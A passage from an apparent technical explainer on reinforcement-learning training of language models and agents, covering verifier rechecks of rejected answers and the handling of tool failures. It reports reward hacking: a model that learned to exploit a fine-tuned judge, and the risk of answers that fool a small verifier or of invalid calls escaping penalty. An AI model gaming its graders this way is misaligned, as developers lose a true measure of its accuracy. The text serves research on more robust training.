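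The same formula would have no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Sumyk and Kosovan used PPO, which compares rewards with a learned prediction instead of a group average. Gupta and Joshi explain that corrections designed for GRPO must be applied after the advantages are calculated.

### Rechecking rejected answers

A second grading step can correct individual rewards. *TinyV* does this with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 638,000 examples of answers labeled for correctness. The rule-based grader checks every answer first, and the small model checks only those the rule-based grader rejects. If the small model classifies a rejected answer as correct, the reward changes from 0 to 1.

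On mathematics problems, this recheck raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, according to Gupta and Joshi. They also point out that the small model's false-positive rate is unreported. That rate matters because the recheck can only add rewards, and the trained model may learn to write wrong answers that the small model accepts. In another mathematics study they describe, a model trained against a fine-tuned judge learned to exploit it, and by about step 450 the rewards no longer reflected real accuracy.

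Rechecking only a sample of rejected answers takes less compute than rechecking them all. One method has a small model recheck about 10% of them, estimates the false-negative rate from the results and adjusts the training signal accordingly. When a grader rejected correct mathematics answers because of their format, the method raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. It failed when the reference answers were the model's own mistakes.

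### Tool failures during training

Tools also fail during training. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) logged 177,700 tool results from agents on nine benchmarks, and 24,510 (14%) were errors. If an agent makes four good searches before the search service fails, it may never answer. If half of the attempts in its group succeeded, the failed attempt gets an advantage of −1, and training discourages every action in it, including the good searches.

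The most direct remedy is to prevent the failures. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a training system for web agents that limits the request rate, stores earlier results, retries after timeouts and switches to a backup search service if the main one fails.

*OpenSearch-VL* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed how training treats the failures that remain. Its agents answer questions about images by searching the web. If three tool calls in a row fail, training excludes everything from the first of those failures onwards. For the steps before it, training keeps a positive advantage and sets a negative one to zero. The advantage can still be positive because the reward includes some credit for good search queries. The table shows the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks.

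| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation of successful runs only | 64.6% |
| Then ordinary GRPO | 67.6% |
| Then GRPO that discards runs with such failures | 67.7% |
| Then GRPO that ignores only the steps after the failure | 69.1% |
| The same, with negative advantages set to zero | 71.8% |

Discarding the runs barely improved results, while keeping their useful first part improved them by up to 4.2 points. This experiment is the most relevant of these to web agents. But the rule applies regardless of who caused the errors, so an agent that sends three invalid calls in a row also avoids a penalty.

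Occasional failures during training seem to do little harm, and some can even help. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), up to 10% of tool calls failed at random, and the agents' later success rate with working tools changed only slightly. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) reports that gradually adding tool failures and unclear instructions made the agent much better at coping with such problems, while its results on standard benchmarks stayed equal or improved slightly. Developers therefore don't need to remove every failure from training, as long as the agents still complete enough tasks to earn rewards.
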